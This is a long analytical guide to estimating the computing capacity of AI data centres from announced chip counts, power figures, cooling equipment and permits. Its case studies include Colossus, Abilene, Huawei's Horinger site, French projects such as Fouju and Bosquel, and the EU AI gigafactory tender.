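DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at its site, according to TechNode (2026). At about 1.8 kW each, they need 0.29 GW. This is only part of the site's eventual power capacity, and later phases will use the rest. Each 950DT has about half the 8-bit speed of an H100, so the chips provide roughly 80,000 H100e, or 5% of Colossus 2's compute. DeepSeek intends to use them for inference and has no current plans to train models on them.

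Excess power can also go to ordinary servers. A campus may include both AI and general cloud buildings, and the sponsor may report the whole campus's power alongside the number of AI chips.

A third explanation is that the announcement leaves some chips out. The Decoder reports that SpaceX's filings list about 540,000 current and planned GPUs, of which 100,000 are H100s. All 540,000 would need about 1.1 GW of IT power, but the company's quarterly report gave its capacity as 1.4 GW. Colossus 1 alone has over 220,000 GPUs, more than the 100,000 H100s on the list. Epoch AI's estimates of 340 MW for all of Colossus 1 and 946 MW for Colossus 2 in June add up to 1.29 GW. That is 8% below the reported capacity, a gap well within the error of those estimates.

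#### When the power is too low for the chips

Low power draw per chip often means the chips are older or custom. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in October 2025 that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts the buildings then in use at 398 MW, or 0.8 kW per chip, which is normal for Trainium2 but would be impossible for GB200s.

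The chip count may also cover several sites while the power figure covers only one. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that Anthropic's model was running on a million Trainium2 chips across Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi. Dividing the 398 MW in Indiana by all million chips would give only 0.4 kW per chip. The frontier ratio for Indiana should use the half-million chips there.

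If no known chip or missing phase explains the figure, either the chip count or the stated power is probably wrong, and the power is usually easier to check.

### Why gigawatts are not equal

Sites with the same power can differ greatly in computing capacity. The next table divides Epoch AI's estimates of IT power by its estimates of capacity:

| Site | Main chips | IT power | H100e | Power per H100e | H100e per GW |
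|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner (Anthropic) | Google TPU v7 | 210 MW | 293,000 | 0.72 kW | 1.40 million |
| Abilene | Nvidia B200, B300 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 0.81 kW | 1.24 million |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200, B300 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 0.84 kW | 1.18 million |
| Colossus 1 | Mostly Nvidia H100, H200 | 340 MW | 276,000 | 1.23 kW | 0.81 million |
| New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium2 | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1.27 kW | 0.79 million |
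| Horinger (Huawei) | Huawei Ascend 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2.10 kW | 0.48 million |

A gigawatt of Horinger's chips would provide 38% as much computing capacity as a gigawatt at Abilene. Chinese and American announcements of "one gigawatt" can therefore refer to clusters with very different computing capacities.

When Epoch AI doesn't know how many chips a site has, it calculates the number from the site's power and the most likely type of chip. The resulting ratio mostly repeats the chip's data sheet specifications, so it isn't an independent measurement of efficiency. The figures for Colossus 2, Abilene and New Carlisle are more reliable because the companies have disclosed chip counts for at least part of each site.

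#### Huawei's site at Horinger

The capacity of the Horinger data center in Inner Mongolia remains uncertain because its owner discloses little. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI estimated it. The campus has three zones of almost identical buildings, but the estimate excludes those in the north zone because they have too little cooling for dense AI servers. Four buildings in the other two zones have enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power.

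Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lowers the power estimate for the four buildings to about 216 MW because only about 76% of racks in the area are reported to be occupied. Three of the buildings, with 170 MW, were running by August, and Epoch AI expects the fourth to start in late December 2026.

Epoch AI estimated the site's chips from what Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened, which gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C is worth 0.76 H100e, so the total is 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye put the site at 7% of Colossus 2, but it is 5.5% of the newer estimate for Colossus 2. Even at the top of the range, the site would need 1.2 kW per H100e, about 50% more than Abilene needs per H100e.

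Newer chips won't necessarily improve Horinger's ratio. Epoch AI expects another building in early 2028 to add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100e, or 3.6 kW per H100e. The Ascend 950DT chips planned for it have a lower peak 8-bit speed than the 910C, though they may be better in ways that H100e doesn't measure.

#### How the choice of chip changes an estimate

The buildings on Google's campus in Omaha, Nebraska, all have the same power, 79 MW. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the first opened in April 2024 with 40,000 H100e, and the third opened in June 2026 with 111,000. Epoch AI expects the fifth to have about 400,000 in mid-2028. If that projection is right, better chips will have raised the computing capacity of a 79 MW building tenfold in four years. An estimate for a site that opens in 2028 should therefore be based on the chips its owner will be able to buy then, or on older ones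 if the owner has already ordered them.

Compute estimates can change a lot even when the power barely changes. In November 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Huawei's data centre at Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, while the power went from 199 to 197 MW. Epoch had assumed that the site used only 910C chips, but the new estimate includes many slower chips, such as 84,000 Nvidia H20s.

A week earlier, Epoch AI had cut its projection for QTS Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100e because it now expects 202,000 of the chips there to be B300s, the generation before Rubin. In June, it had projected that Cedar Rapids would set the record in November 2027 with 3.5 million H100e. If the opening date hasn't moved, the new figure lowers the expected frontier for that month by about a third, to just above the 2.1 million expected at Colossus 2. A cluster due then would have a frontier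 ratio about 55% higher than the June projection implied.

### Traps in chip counts

#### Superchips and racks

Nvidia's "GB200" can refer to one GPU or two. Strictly, a GB200 is a superchip with two B200 GPUs and one CPU, and TweakTown's *NVIDIA's full-spec Blackwell B200 AI GPU uses 1200W of power* gives the superchip's total power as 2,700 watts. But Epoch AI finds that people in the industry usually mean single GPUs when they count GB200s. An order for "50,000 GB200s" therefore probably provides 126,000 H100e of compute, but could provide 253,000.

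Power draw can show whether a chip count refers to single GPUs or superchips. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a building with 103 MW of IT power holds 50,000 GB200s. That is 2.06 kW each, so the count must refer to single GPUs. 50,000 superchips would need about 209 MW, twice what the building has.

Some writers use the name of the rack for a single chip. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) lists Colossus 1 as having roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s and about 30,000 "GB200 NVL72", with about 300 MW of power. 30,000 racks of 72 GPUs each would need 4.5 GW. If the 30,000 are single GPUs, the whole site needs about 340 MW, which matches Epoch AI's estimate.

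The count for the Nvidia and OpenAI deal may have a similar problem. OpenAI (2025) announced a letter of intent for at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems, starting with the Rubin generation. TweakTown's *OpenAI and NVIDIA's new AI project requires 4-5 million GPUs* reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang equated the 10 GW with 4–5 million GPUs. But 10 GW of IT power would run only 2.9 million Rubin GPUs at 3.5 kW each. Each Rubin GPU contains two large pieces of silicon, and counting these separately would give 5.7 million, or 4.8 million if the 10 GW is facility power with a peak PUE of 1.2. Huang may have counted that way, or used the power draw of the older chips.

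#### Undefined generations

Fluidstack called its 500,000 processors "next-generation" but, as Data Center Dynamics noted, gave no information about the hardware. In February 2025, "next-generation" could have meant the GB200, which was just reaching customers, or Rubin, which was due in time for the later stages. The stated 1 GW is consistent with 500,000 GB200s, but 500,000 Rubins would need about 1.7 GW.

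Knowing the chip model isn't always enough to determine its power draw. TweakTown reports that Nvidia also sells the B200 in servers where it uses about 1,000 watts instead of 1,200, with somewhat lower performance.

#### Sparsity and number formats

Nvidia quotes an 8-bit speed of about 10 × 10^15 operations a second for the GB200's GPU, but this figure assumes sparsity, which doubles the speed. Dividing it by the H100's speed without sparsity, 1.979 × 10^15, gives 5.1 H100e, twice the correct figure. The quoted speed must be halved first. Dividing a chip's quoted speed by the H100's quoted speed with sparsity, 3.958 × 10^15, also gives the right answer because the doubling cancels out.

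The number format causes a similar error. Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers, so sponsors can announce a larger total by quoting the 4-bit speed. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* (2025) lists the same system at 1 zettaflop (10^21 operations a second) at 4 bits and 524 exaflops (524 × 10^18) at 8 bits. The 8-bit figure gives 265,000 H100e. Using the 4-bit figure by mistake would give 505,000.

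#### H100-equivalents reported as chips

Abilene has about 400,000 GPUs, equivalent to 1.019 million H100e. A report that it has "a million chips" would overstate the GPU count by a factor of 2.5, and anyone who converted that million to H100e would get 2.5 million.

The opposite mistake, recording a number of chips as H100e, can make a site look too small. Hess and Sieker's policy brief listed a Fluidstack campus near Paris with 500,000 H100e in 2026. Fluidstack had promised close to 500,000 processors in France in the same year. If the two are the same project, the brief may have made this mistake. The planned capacity would then be about 1.26 million H100e, and its ratio to Colossus 2 would be 0.86 instead of 0.34.

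### Peak performance and usable compute

All the capacities so far are peak figures. In a real training run, chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and the whole run may stop when one of them fails:

```
usable compute  =  peak capacity × utilisation × share of time the run is active
```

Utilisation is the number of useful operations per second during the training run, divided by the chips' peak speed. Few developers publish it for their leading models. In 2024, Meta reported 38–43% for the largest version of Llama 3.1, which it trained on up to 16,384 H100s. Meta used a 16-bit format, in which an H100's peak speed is half its 8-bit peak, so the run achieved about 20% of the 8-bit peak used to calculate H100e.

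Meta also counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, almost eight a day, though the run was active more than 90% of the time. If the rate per chip stayed the same, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour, or 47 times a day, and a run on 500,000 chips would stop about every six minutes. Developers therefore have to save their progress often and replace failed chips quickly, or arrange the run so that the remaining chips can continue.

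If the 100,000 GB200s in the example were active 90% of the time, they would provide about 46,000 H100e of usable compute at 20% utilisation of their 8-bit peak, and 91,000 H100e at 40%. The higher figure may be closer for a current run, because Epoch AI believes most leading runs now use 8-bit numbers. But Meta's figures are more than two years old, and both chips and training software have changed since then.

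Power consumption is a poor proxy for utilisation, because a chip can draw nearly full power while performing useful operations at less than half its peak rate. Average consumption also gives too low a chip count. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres use 60–80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. If a utility reports that a site used 700 MW on average, dividing by 2.09 kW gives 335,000 GB200s, but the site could have 420,000–560,000.

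If the announced cluster and the largest existing one are about equally efficient, utilisation cancels out of the frontier ratio and an analyst can compare peak figures directly. This assumption is reasonable for two clusters with the same Nvidia chips and experienced operators, but weaker for other hardware. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts in H100-equivalents but cautions against relying on operations per second alone, and Epoch AI reports that the software for Chinese chips is less stable and less well documented than Nvidia's. If Horinger achieved half of Colossus 2's utilisation in training, its effective ratio would fall from 0.055 to 0.027.

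## Checking an announcement against what is built

A large data centre needs land, permits, a power line and cooling equipment. Most of these leave a public record or show up in satellite images, often long before the first chip arrives. An analyst can use this evidence to improve the probabilities in the firmness factor. Once a site is running, the analyst can also use it to replace the spending-based estimate with a measurement.

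### From a plot of land to working chips

The table gives a rough probability for each stage. Each row assumes that the project also has everything in the rows above it.

| Evidence so far | Where to find it | Chance that the phase opens on time |
|---|---|---|
| A named site | Press releases, council records | 0.10 |
| A grid contract with dates | The grid operator | 0.25 |
| Environmental and building permits | Local authorities | 0.40 |
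| Building work and signed financing | Satellite pictures, company filings | 0.65 |
| A roof, a substation, generators and cooling units | Satellite pictures | 0.85 |
| Installed chips | Company statements | 0.95 |

Only the 0.65 is based on data, namely the base rates of delay discussed earlier, and the other values are judgements. The values apply to one phase at a time, because cooling units beside the first building are weak evidence about the fifth. The order can also vary, as it did at Abilene.

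A grid contract is only limited evidence that a data centre will be built and use all the power contracted. Sia Partners' *Les data centers, révélateurs des tensions du numérique* (2026) reports that developers in France apply for connections before they make a final decision to invest. It also cites figures from RTE, the French high-voltage grid operator, that data centres were using only 120 MW of the 800 MW they had contracted. Some of that gap is normal, since new sites fill up gradually. A contract still helps set an upper limit on a site's computing capacity, because the site cannot run more chips than its grid connection and its own generators can power.

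Permits for backup generators also help in estimating a facility's power capacity. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American developers normally need an air-quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Sixty 3 MW generators would suggest a facility of about 180 MW. However, Epoch AI warns that some sites have much less backup capacity than their peak load, and that this is increasingly common at the largest sites.

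Chips for some countries, such as the United Arab Emirates, have also needed an American export licence. Without it, a finished building may stand empty, so the analyst should multiply the probability in the table by the chance of getting the licence.

### How Epoch AI measures a site

Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports, databases and social media. Sometimes it has only a rough location. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched satellite pictures of the county and found a large area of cleared land. They recognised the buildings there as Amazon's because they matched the company's buildings in Indiana.

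From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI tells them apart by three features in combination:

- cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, usually rectangular units with fans on top
- a row of backup generators beside the building
- a substation nearby

Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are detailed enough to show when the land was cleared and the roofs went up. Counting the cooling fans requires commercial images with a resolution of 30 cm per pixel or finer.

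The cooling equipment then gives an estimate of power, because almost all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how a unit's capacity depends on the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of the unit. It then converts the cooling capacity into IT power:

```
IT power  =  capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead
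```

Suppose a building has 90 chillers of 1.5 MW each, or 135 MW of cooling. Dividing by a cooling overhead of 1.2, which covers heat from power supplies and lighting, gives about 113 MW of IT power. Multiplying that by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives about 158 MW of facility power.

#### How accurate the estimates are

In the two cases where Epoch AI could learn the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact. In other cases, it compared the model's predictions with a reference value, such as the IT power calculated from a known number of chips, and the predictions were between 77% and 118% of that value.

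That range probably makes the model look more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI found larger errors at first and then adjusted the model partly to fit the same reference values. The wider margin given earlier, a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time, is a better guide for a new site. For the 113 MW building, that margin gives a range of 80 to 158 MW. The error could in principle be larger still, because a cooling unit can remove as much as twice or as little as half the heat the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it.

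The first step worked well for Google's campus in Omaha. One picture shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit states a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which comes to 211.7 MW by the industry's rule of thumb that 3 gallons a minute carry away 4,396 watts. But Epoch AI lists the buildings at only 79 MW of IT power each. The towers must have a lot of spare capacity or serve more than one building, so even an exact figure for cooling can leave the IT power uncertain.

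#### Six sources on Abilene

For Abilene, Epoch AI had six sources on facility power per building, including direct reports and its own cooling and chip models. Their estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW. After comparing them, Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent figure, rather than the midpoint, which is 12% higher. That gives 1.18 GW for the site's eight buildings, compared with 1.11 to 1.52 GW across the full range of estimates.

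An estimate can also lag behind what has been built. Epoch AI's changelog listed Abilene at 421 MW of IT power until 28 October 2026, when a revision raised the figure to 618 MW. On 1 November Epoch raised it again, to 824 MW and 1.019 million H100e, so anyone who checked on 27 October would have recorded about half the capacity listed five days later.

#### The wrong kind of fan

The error was much bigger at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, where Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers. As a result, the model gave 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. A cooling tower removes heat by evaporating water, which is far more effective than blowing air over a hot surface. At Omaha, each fan on a tower accounts for about 15 MW.

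The size of the building exposed the mistake. Anyone using the method on a new site should make a similar check, ideally against a permit or a chip count, because a correct fan count can still give a wrong estimate if the type of machine is misidentified.

### What the method misses

As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%, so adding up the listed sites gives a poor estimate of the total for the world or a country. Comparisons with the largest site are more reliable, because very large sites attract attention and Epoch AI prioritizes them. Many of the missing sites are probably below 100 MW.

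The database includes a planned site only if construction has started and Epoch AI sees a significant chance that the owner will finish it. It is a bad sign if a gigawatt campus due to open next year is missing from the database, though the absence of a 50 MW site means very little.

Some buildings' cooling is also hard to see. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. For now, Epoch AI cannot apply its cooling model to these buildings, though it expects the design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space.

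Satellite pictures can't show who uses the chips, and cloud companies often keep their rental deals secret. Sometimes even the owner is uncertain. On 30 October, Epoch AI listed Meta as the owner and user of the chips planned for Cedar Rapids, one of the largest sites under construction, but marked both entries as speculative. A measurement can therefore establish whether a cluster is large enough, but not whether one developer controls enough of it.

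### The French projects in late 2026

The €109 billion of AI investment France announced in February 2025 included €64.4 billion for complete AI data centres, and two projects made up €60 billion of that. Neither project was running by late 2026, and only one still had its original developer.

| Project | Announced in February 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MGX campus, Fouju | €30–50 billion, 1 GW | Grid contract and permits in place, building work since September |
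| Fluidstack, Bosquel | €10 billion at first, 1 GW | Abandoned by Fluidstack, with new developers since June |
| Brookfield's Data4 | €15 billion, several regions | €5 billion campus launched at Escaudain, Cambrai still planned |
| Mistral, Bruyères-le-Châtel | No amount | 44 MW data centre running |

#### Fouju

Fouju is a village of 650 people south-east of Paris, where the Emirati fund MGX and its partners plan a site called Campus IA. Brie des Rivières et Châteaux's *Calendrier du projet Campus IA* (2026), a timeline from the local authority, gives the main steps:

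| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | France and the UAE announce their AI partnership |
| October–November 2025 | Public consultation |
| 26 January 2026 | Grid contract |
| April–May 2026 | Formal public inquiry |
| 29 July 2026 | Environmental authorisations |
| 28 August 2026 | Building permit for the first phase |
| September 2026 | Building work starts |
| Early 2028 | First three data centres due to open |

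The project took 19 months to go from announcement to first building work, even with the president's support and a new fast-track procedure for the grid. Archaeologists also had to dig up 15 hectares. According to Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*, an AFP report from June, some residents were worried after the regional environment authority called the scale of the project "extraordinary".

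The grid contract is the best guide to size. Under the terms published by RTE (2026), Fouju gets 240 MW by the end of 2027 and 700 MW before the end of 2029, with equipment that could eventually carry 1,400 MW. If the site depends on the grid, the first phase can have at most 170–200 MW of IT power, enough for 205,000 to 240,000 H100e with chips like the GB200. That would be a very large AI cluster for France, but about 6% of the 3.7 million H100e that Epoch AI projected Meta's Hyperion would have in January 2028, or perhaps 8% with newer chips.

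Less is public about the money. The investment figure was €8.5 billion when the partners presented the campus in May 2025, according to Gulf News' *Nvidia, UAE’s MGX plan to build Europe’s largest data center*. That is 17% of the €50 billion headline figure. At $38 billion per gigawatt and the July 2026 exchange rate, €8.5 billion would buy about 0.26 GW of IT power, which could cover a complete first phase and little more. Clemessy's *Campus AI* (2026) reports a contract worth more than €120 million, or about 0.2% of the €50 billion, with the builder Eiffage for the substation and shared works.

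Mistral, a shareholder in the Fouju project, reserved up to 200 MW there in June 2026. If that is IT power, Mistral could fill the whole first phase, which would satisfy the condition that one developer controls enough of the site. But the project depends heavily on MGX, which controls 70% of it, as Petitjean (2026) reports in *MGX, the shady Emirati fund behind France’s flagship sovereign data center*.

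The first phase has its permits, so the table of probabilities puts it at 0.40, or up to 0.65 if its financing is signed. The later phases have little besides a grid contract.

#### Bosquel

Fluidstack's project had weaker backing from the start. World Nuclear News' *France tempts AI firms with its nuclear electricity* described a memorandum of understanding with the French government, "strong interest" from financial partners and a first phase that would open in 2026, none of which obliged anyone to pay.

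In March 2026, Fluidstack dropped the project and a second one south of Paris tied to Mistral. The Energy Mag's *Fluidstack Abandons $11B France AI Data Center Projects, Pivoting to US expansion* (2026) links the decision to larger contracts the company had won in the United States. The site had good access to power and the local authorities had chosen Fluidstack for it, so the company seems to have left for better business elsewhere.

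The Bosquel site still attracted investment. StorageNewsletter's *Choose France Summit 2026* (2026) reports that SoftBank and the French company Sesterce announced in June that they would build a 1 GW AI data centre there. Because this is a new investment, an analyst who keeps one record per site would replace Fluidstack's gigawatt with the new one and start again at the top of the table of probabilities. This avoids adding the two together and recording 2 GW for Bosquel.

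#### Data4 and Mistral

Data4 (2026) launched a €5 billion campus on a former industrial site at Escaudain in June. A government list puts the potential grid connection there at more than 700 MW, so the investment is about €7 million per megawatt at most. That is less than a data centre usually costs without chips, so someone else will have to pay for the chips. Data4's other large site, near Cambrai, is behind schedule. DC Byte, which tracks data centres, expected work on up to 1 GW to begin there by early 2026, but Data Center Map's *DATA4 Cambrai* still lists the campus as planned.

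Mistral's project is the smallest of the four and has made the most progress. In March, Mistral completed an $830 million loan for 13,800 Nvidia GPUs, according to Laurent's *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU* (2026). That is about $60,000 per GPU, close to Bernstein's estimate of $57,000 for one in a GB200 rack, so the loan could pay for nearly all of the hardware. By June, Mistral's 44 MW data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel was running with 18,000 GB200s, according to ChatAI's *Mistral Brings New AI Infrastructure Online as France Expands Its AI Footprint* (2026). This count may be higher because the loan covers only some of the chips. With 18,000 GB200s, the site has about 46,000 H100e, or 3% of Colossus 2's capacity.

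#### The government's own count

The French government reports its progress in sites and gigawatts. In January 2026, the Ministère de l'Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique's *Rencontres des Centres de données* (2026) counted 63 suitable sites, of which 26 had a developer. Developers were looking for 28.6 GW, of which 5.8 GW (20%) had both a site and a commitment to connect it to the grid.

Most of the 5.8 GW may predate the summit. RTE had already signed connections for 4.5 GW by September 2024, five months before the summit, according to Sia Partners. The two counts may use different definitions, but if they are comparable, the summit and the following year added only about 1.3 GW. The ministry also reported that more than 75% of the 13 developers with announced projects had secured a site or were in the process of doing so, a figure that combines finished and unfinished deals.

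### The British "phantom investments"

On 9 March 2026, the *Guardian* published an investigation into the AI investments that the British government had promoted. According to a summary in AInauten News' *Revealed* (2026), the newspaper found the programme full of "phantom investments" and shaky accounting. The examples included data centres that companies had rented instead of building, and a promised supercomputer site in Essex that was still a scaffolding yard.

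These two complaints affect an estimate of computing capacity differently. A rented building can still add capacity if the company fills it with new chips, as with CoreWeave's £1 billion, but a scaffolding yard provides none.

Microsoft abandoned the Essex site, Loughton, in October. The Next Web had already reported in July that Nscale could not get the electricity to switch on its planned £2 billion data centre, according to Slashdot's *Planned UK Data Center Delayed Until 2030s Over Power Grid Delays* (2026). On 3 October, *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* (Cawley, 2026) reported that the wait for grid power would last years.

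An analyst who visited the site in March would have had a warning seven months before the tenant left. The warning would not have been conclusive, because Microsoft had announced its part in the project only six months before the visit, and many real projects have nothing built by then. Asking the grid operator would probably have revealed more.

A second *Guardian* investigation, in July, found that the developers of an £8.2 billion data centre in rural Scotland had misrepresented their plans to bring a nuclear reactor's worth of electricity to the site, according to Prolific North's *£8.2bn Scottish datacentre development running out of steam?* (2026). A developer's own statement about its grid connection is therefore much weaker evidence than one from the grid operator. At Fouju, the grid operator, RTE, published the amounts of power and the dates jointly with the developer.

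### What an empty site shows after one year and after two

How much an empty site matters depends on how long construction should take. Epoch AI tracks three dates for large American campuses: the start of land clearing or construction, the first sign of operation, and the point at which facility power reaches 1 GW. Construction at Abilene began in the second quarter of 2024. Two buildings were running by March 2026, at most 23 months later. The site had passed 1 GW by 1 November 2026, 28 to 31 months after construction began.

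Other data centres typically take 12–18 months to build, a reasonable range for a first phase. The table adds these times to the date an analyst finds the site still empty.

| Still no construction | First phase opens, at the earliest | 1 GW opens, at Abilene's pace |
|---|---|---|
| One year after the announcement | 24–30 months after the announcement | 40–43 months after |
| Two years after the announcement | 36–42 months after | 52–55 months after |

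If a site is still empty after one year, a promise to open within 18 months has failed, but a promise to finish a gigawatt in four years can still be met. If the site is still empty after two years, the four-year promise has failed too. The delay also lowers the frontier ratio. These limits may not hold for a builder who moves into an existing building, which can be faster.

An empty site also makes it less likely that anyone will ever build there. The size of this effect depends on how many genuine projects would still be empty at the same point:

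```
chance after seeing no construction  =  p × m / (p × m + 1 − p)

p  =  chance, before looking, that the project will be built
m  =  share of genuine projects that would still show no construction
```

Suppose p is 50%. The values of m below are guesses, based on Abilene, where work began more than six months before the announcement, and Fouju, where it began 19 months after.

| | m after one year | Chance after one year | m after two years | Chance after two years |
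|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast permits, as in Texas | 0.2 | 17% | 0.05 | 5% |
| Slow permits, as in France | 0.7 | 41% | 0.2 | 17% |

A year without construction is therefore a serious warning sign in Texas and a mild one in France. Two years is a bad sign in both, though less so for a project that has just received its last permit than for one that has never applied for any.

In February 2026, a year after the Paris summit, construction had not started at Fouju or Bosquel. An analyst could not have told from satellite pictures which project would survive, but the paperwork could have helped. Both sites were on the government's fast-track list, but Fouju's contract of 26 January was the first that RTE had signed under that procedure, so Bosquel didn't have one. Fluidstack withdrew from Bosquel less than two months later.

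## A full estimate for the EU's AI gigafactories

Each AI gigafactory needs an investment of at least €4–5 billion, according to EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), the final rules of the tender. At the July 2026 exchange rate and Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt, that buys:

```
money     =  €4–5 billion × 1.14                    =  $4.6–5.7 billion
IT power  =  $4.6–5.7 billion / $38 billion per GW  =  0.12–0.15 GW
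chips     =  0.12–0.15 GW / 2.09 kW per chip        =  57,000–72,000 GB200s
capacity  =  57,000–72,000 × 2.53                   =  145,000–182,000 H100e
```

That is 10–12% of Colossus 2's capacity today.

The calculation assumes that all the money pays for a complete data centre. The rules describe the money as the investment needed to "develop, deploy and operate" a gigafactory, so some of it may go to running costs. If it also covers five years of operation, the capacity is 8% lower.

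The sum could also be too low. Because of the 17% cap on the EU's purchases, a large project can receive the full €1 billion only if it spends €5.9 billion on computing infrastructure, or about €8.6 billion including the buildings.

The tender's power requirements suggest that €4–5 billion is about right for a complete site. A medium gigafactory needs 120 MW of IT load in its second phase and a large one needs 150 MW, unless the bidder can justify less. At $38 billion per gigawatt, these would cost €4 billion and €5 billion. However, EuroHPC JU defines IT load loosely and seems to include some cooling, so the computers themselves could use less power.

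### Other costs and newer chips

The sites will open in 2028 or later, when most buyers will choose newer chips than the GB200. Nvidia lists its Rubin GPU's peak 8-bit speed as 17.5 × 10^15 operations a second without sparsity, so each one counts as 8.8 H100e. The second and third rows of the table use Bernstein's costs.

| Chip and cost per GW of IT power | IT power | Chips | H100e | Share of Colossus 2 |
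|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 at $38 billion | 0.12–0.15 GW | 57,000–72,000 | 145,000–182,000 | 10–12% |
| GB200 at $42 billion | 0.11–0.14 GW | 52,000–65,000 | 131,000–164,000 | 9–11% |
| Rubin at $45 billion | 0.10–0.13 GW | 29,000–36,000 | 256,000–320,000 | 17–22% |

For the same money, a buyer gets half as many chips with Rubin but about 75% more computing power. The base case for the rest of the estimate is therefore a €5 billion site with Rubin chips, which would provide 320,000 H100e.

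### What the tender counts as a chip

Press reports described much larger sites. ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that each gigafactory would have at least 100,000 "cutting-edge AI chips". The non-binding slides from EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026) gave the minimum in H100-equivalents.

The final rules settle the question in favour of H100-equivalents, with the same minimums as the slides:

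| Gigafactory | Phase 1 | Phase 2, in total |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 25,000 | 75,000 |
| Large | 40,000 | 100,000 |

EuroHPC JU compares these with JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany with about 24,000 H100-equivalents. The Associated Press story also described the gigafactories as roughly four times more powerful than existing EU sites, which is consistent with 100,000 H100-equivalents. A site with 100,000 GB200s would be about 14 times as powerful as JUPITER by the tender's measure.

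That measure is an index. Bidders multiply their number of chips by a score, which is 1.00 for an H100, 3.44 for a GB200 and 7.26 for a Rubin in a standard rack. A large gigafactory can therefore meet its final minimum with 29,000 GB200s or 13,800 Rubins. The cost depends heavily on which reading is correct:

| Meaning of "100,000" | IT power | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 by the index, using GB200s | 61 MW | €2.0 billion |
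| 100,000 by the index, using Rubins | 48 MW | €1.9 billion |
| 100,000 actual GB200s | 209 MW | €7.0 billion |
| 100,000 actual Rubins | 350 MW | €13.8 billion |

A budget of €4–5 billion would pay for the first reading at least twice over, but for at most 72% of 100,000 GB200s or 36% of 100,000 Rubins. Running 100,000 of either chip would also take more than 150 MW. The surplus under the first reading probably comes from planning around old hardware, because 100,000 actual H100s would need about 140 MW, nearly the full 150 MW.

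#### Why the index differs from H100e

The tender's H100-equivalents are not the same as H100e, which depend only on peak 8-bit speed. The index combines several number formats and also counts memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory:

```
score for one format  =  1 / (1 / (intensity × bandwidth / 0.001) + 1 / speed)
index                 =  sum of (weight × score) over all formats / 501.08
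```

Intensity is a fixed value for each format, and 501.08 is the H100's total. For 4-bit numbers, the intensity is 1 and the weight is 0.1125. A GB200 has a bandwidth of 8 trillion bytes a second and a 4-bit speed of 10,000 trillion operations a second:

```
4-bit score       =  1 / (1/8,000 + 1/10,000)  =  4,444
part of the index =  0.1125 × 4,444 / 501.08   =  1.0
```

The H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic, so it scores zero on that part of the index. Without that part, the GB200 would score 2.44, close to its 2.53 H100e. A site that scores 100,000 on the index therefore has only about 74,000 H100e if it uses GB200s. If it uses Rubins, it has about 122,000 H100e, because Rubin's lead over the H100 is larger at 8 bits than on the index.

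#### How little the first phase requires

A large gigafactory can meet its phase 1 minimum with about 5,500 Rubins, which fill 77 racks and cost about €0.8 billion, including the building. Mistral's data centre south of Paris already exceeds this minimum, with 18,000 GB200s that score about 62,000 on the index against the required 40,000.

Bidders have some reason to exceed the minimum, but not by much. Raising the final size of a large site from 100,000 to 200,000 on the index adds 5 points out of 100 to the bid's overall score. Going above 200,000 adds no further points, and the base case already reaches 263,000. The full phase 1 payment is a stronger incentive, because a large project must spend almost €1.2 billion on computing infrastructure to collect all €200 million from the EU.

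### When the two phases would open

The 3 December deadline has been extended for both types of site. On 5 November, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027, to give governments time to approve their contributions. At the end of November, El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reported another extension for large sites, to 30 December. The Commission still expected to choose winners in early 2027.

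The slides allow six to eleven weeks between the deadline and the signing of contracts, so the winners of the large sites could sign by mid-March 2027. They would then have up to 18 months, until about September 2028, to start operating. That is ambitious for an empty site, since Fouju took 19 months just to start construction.

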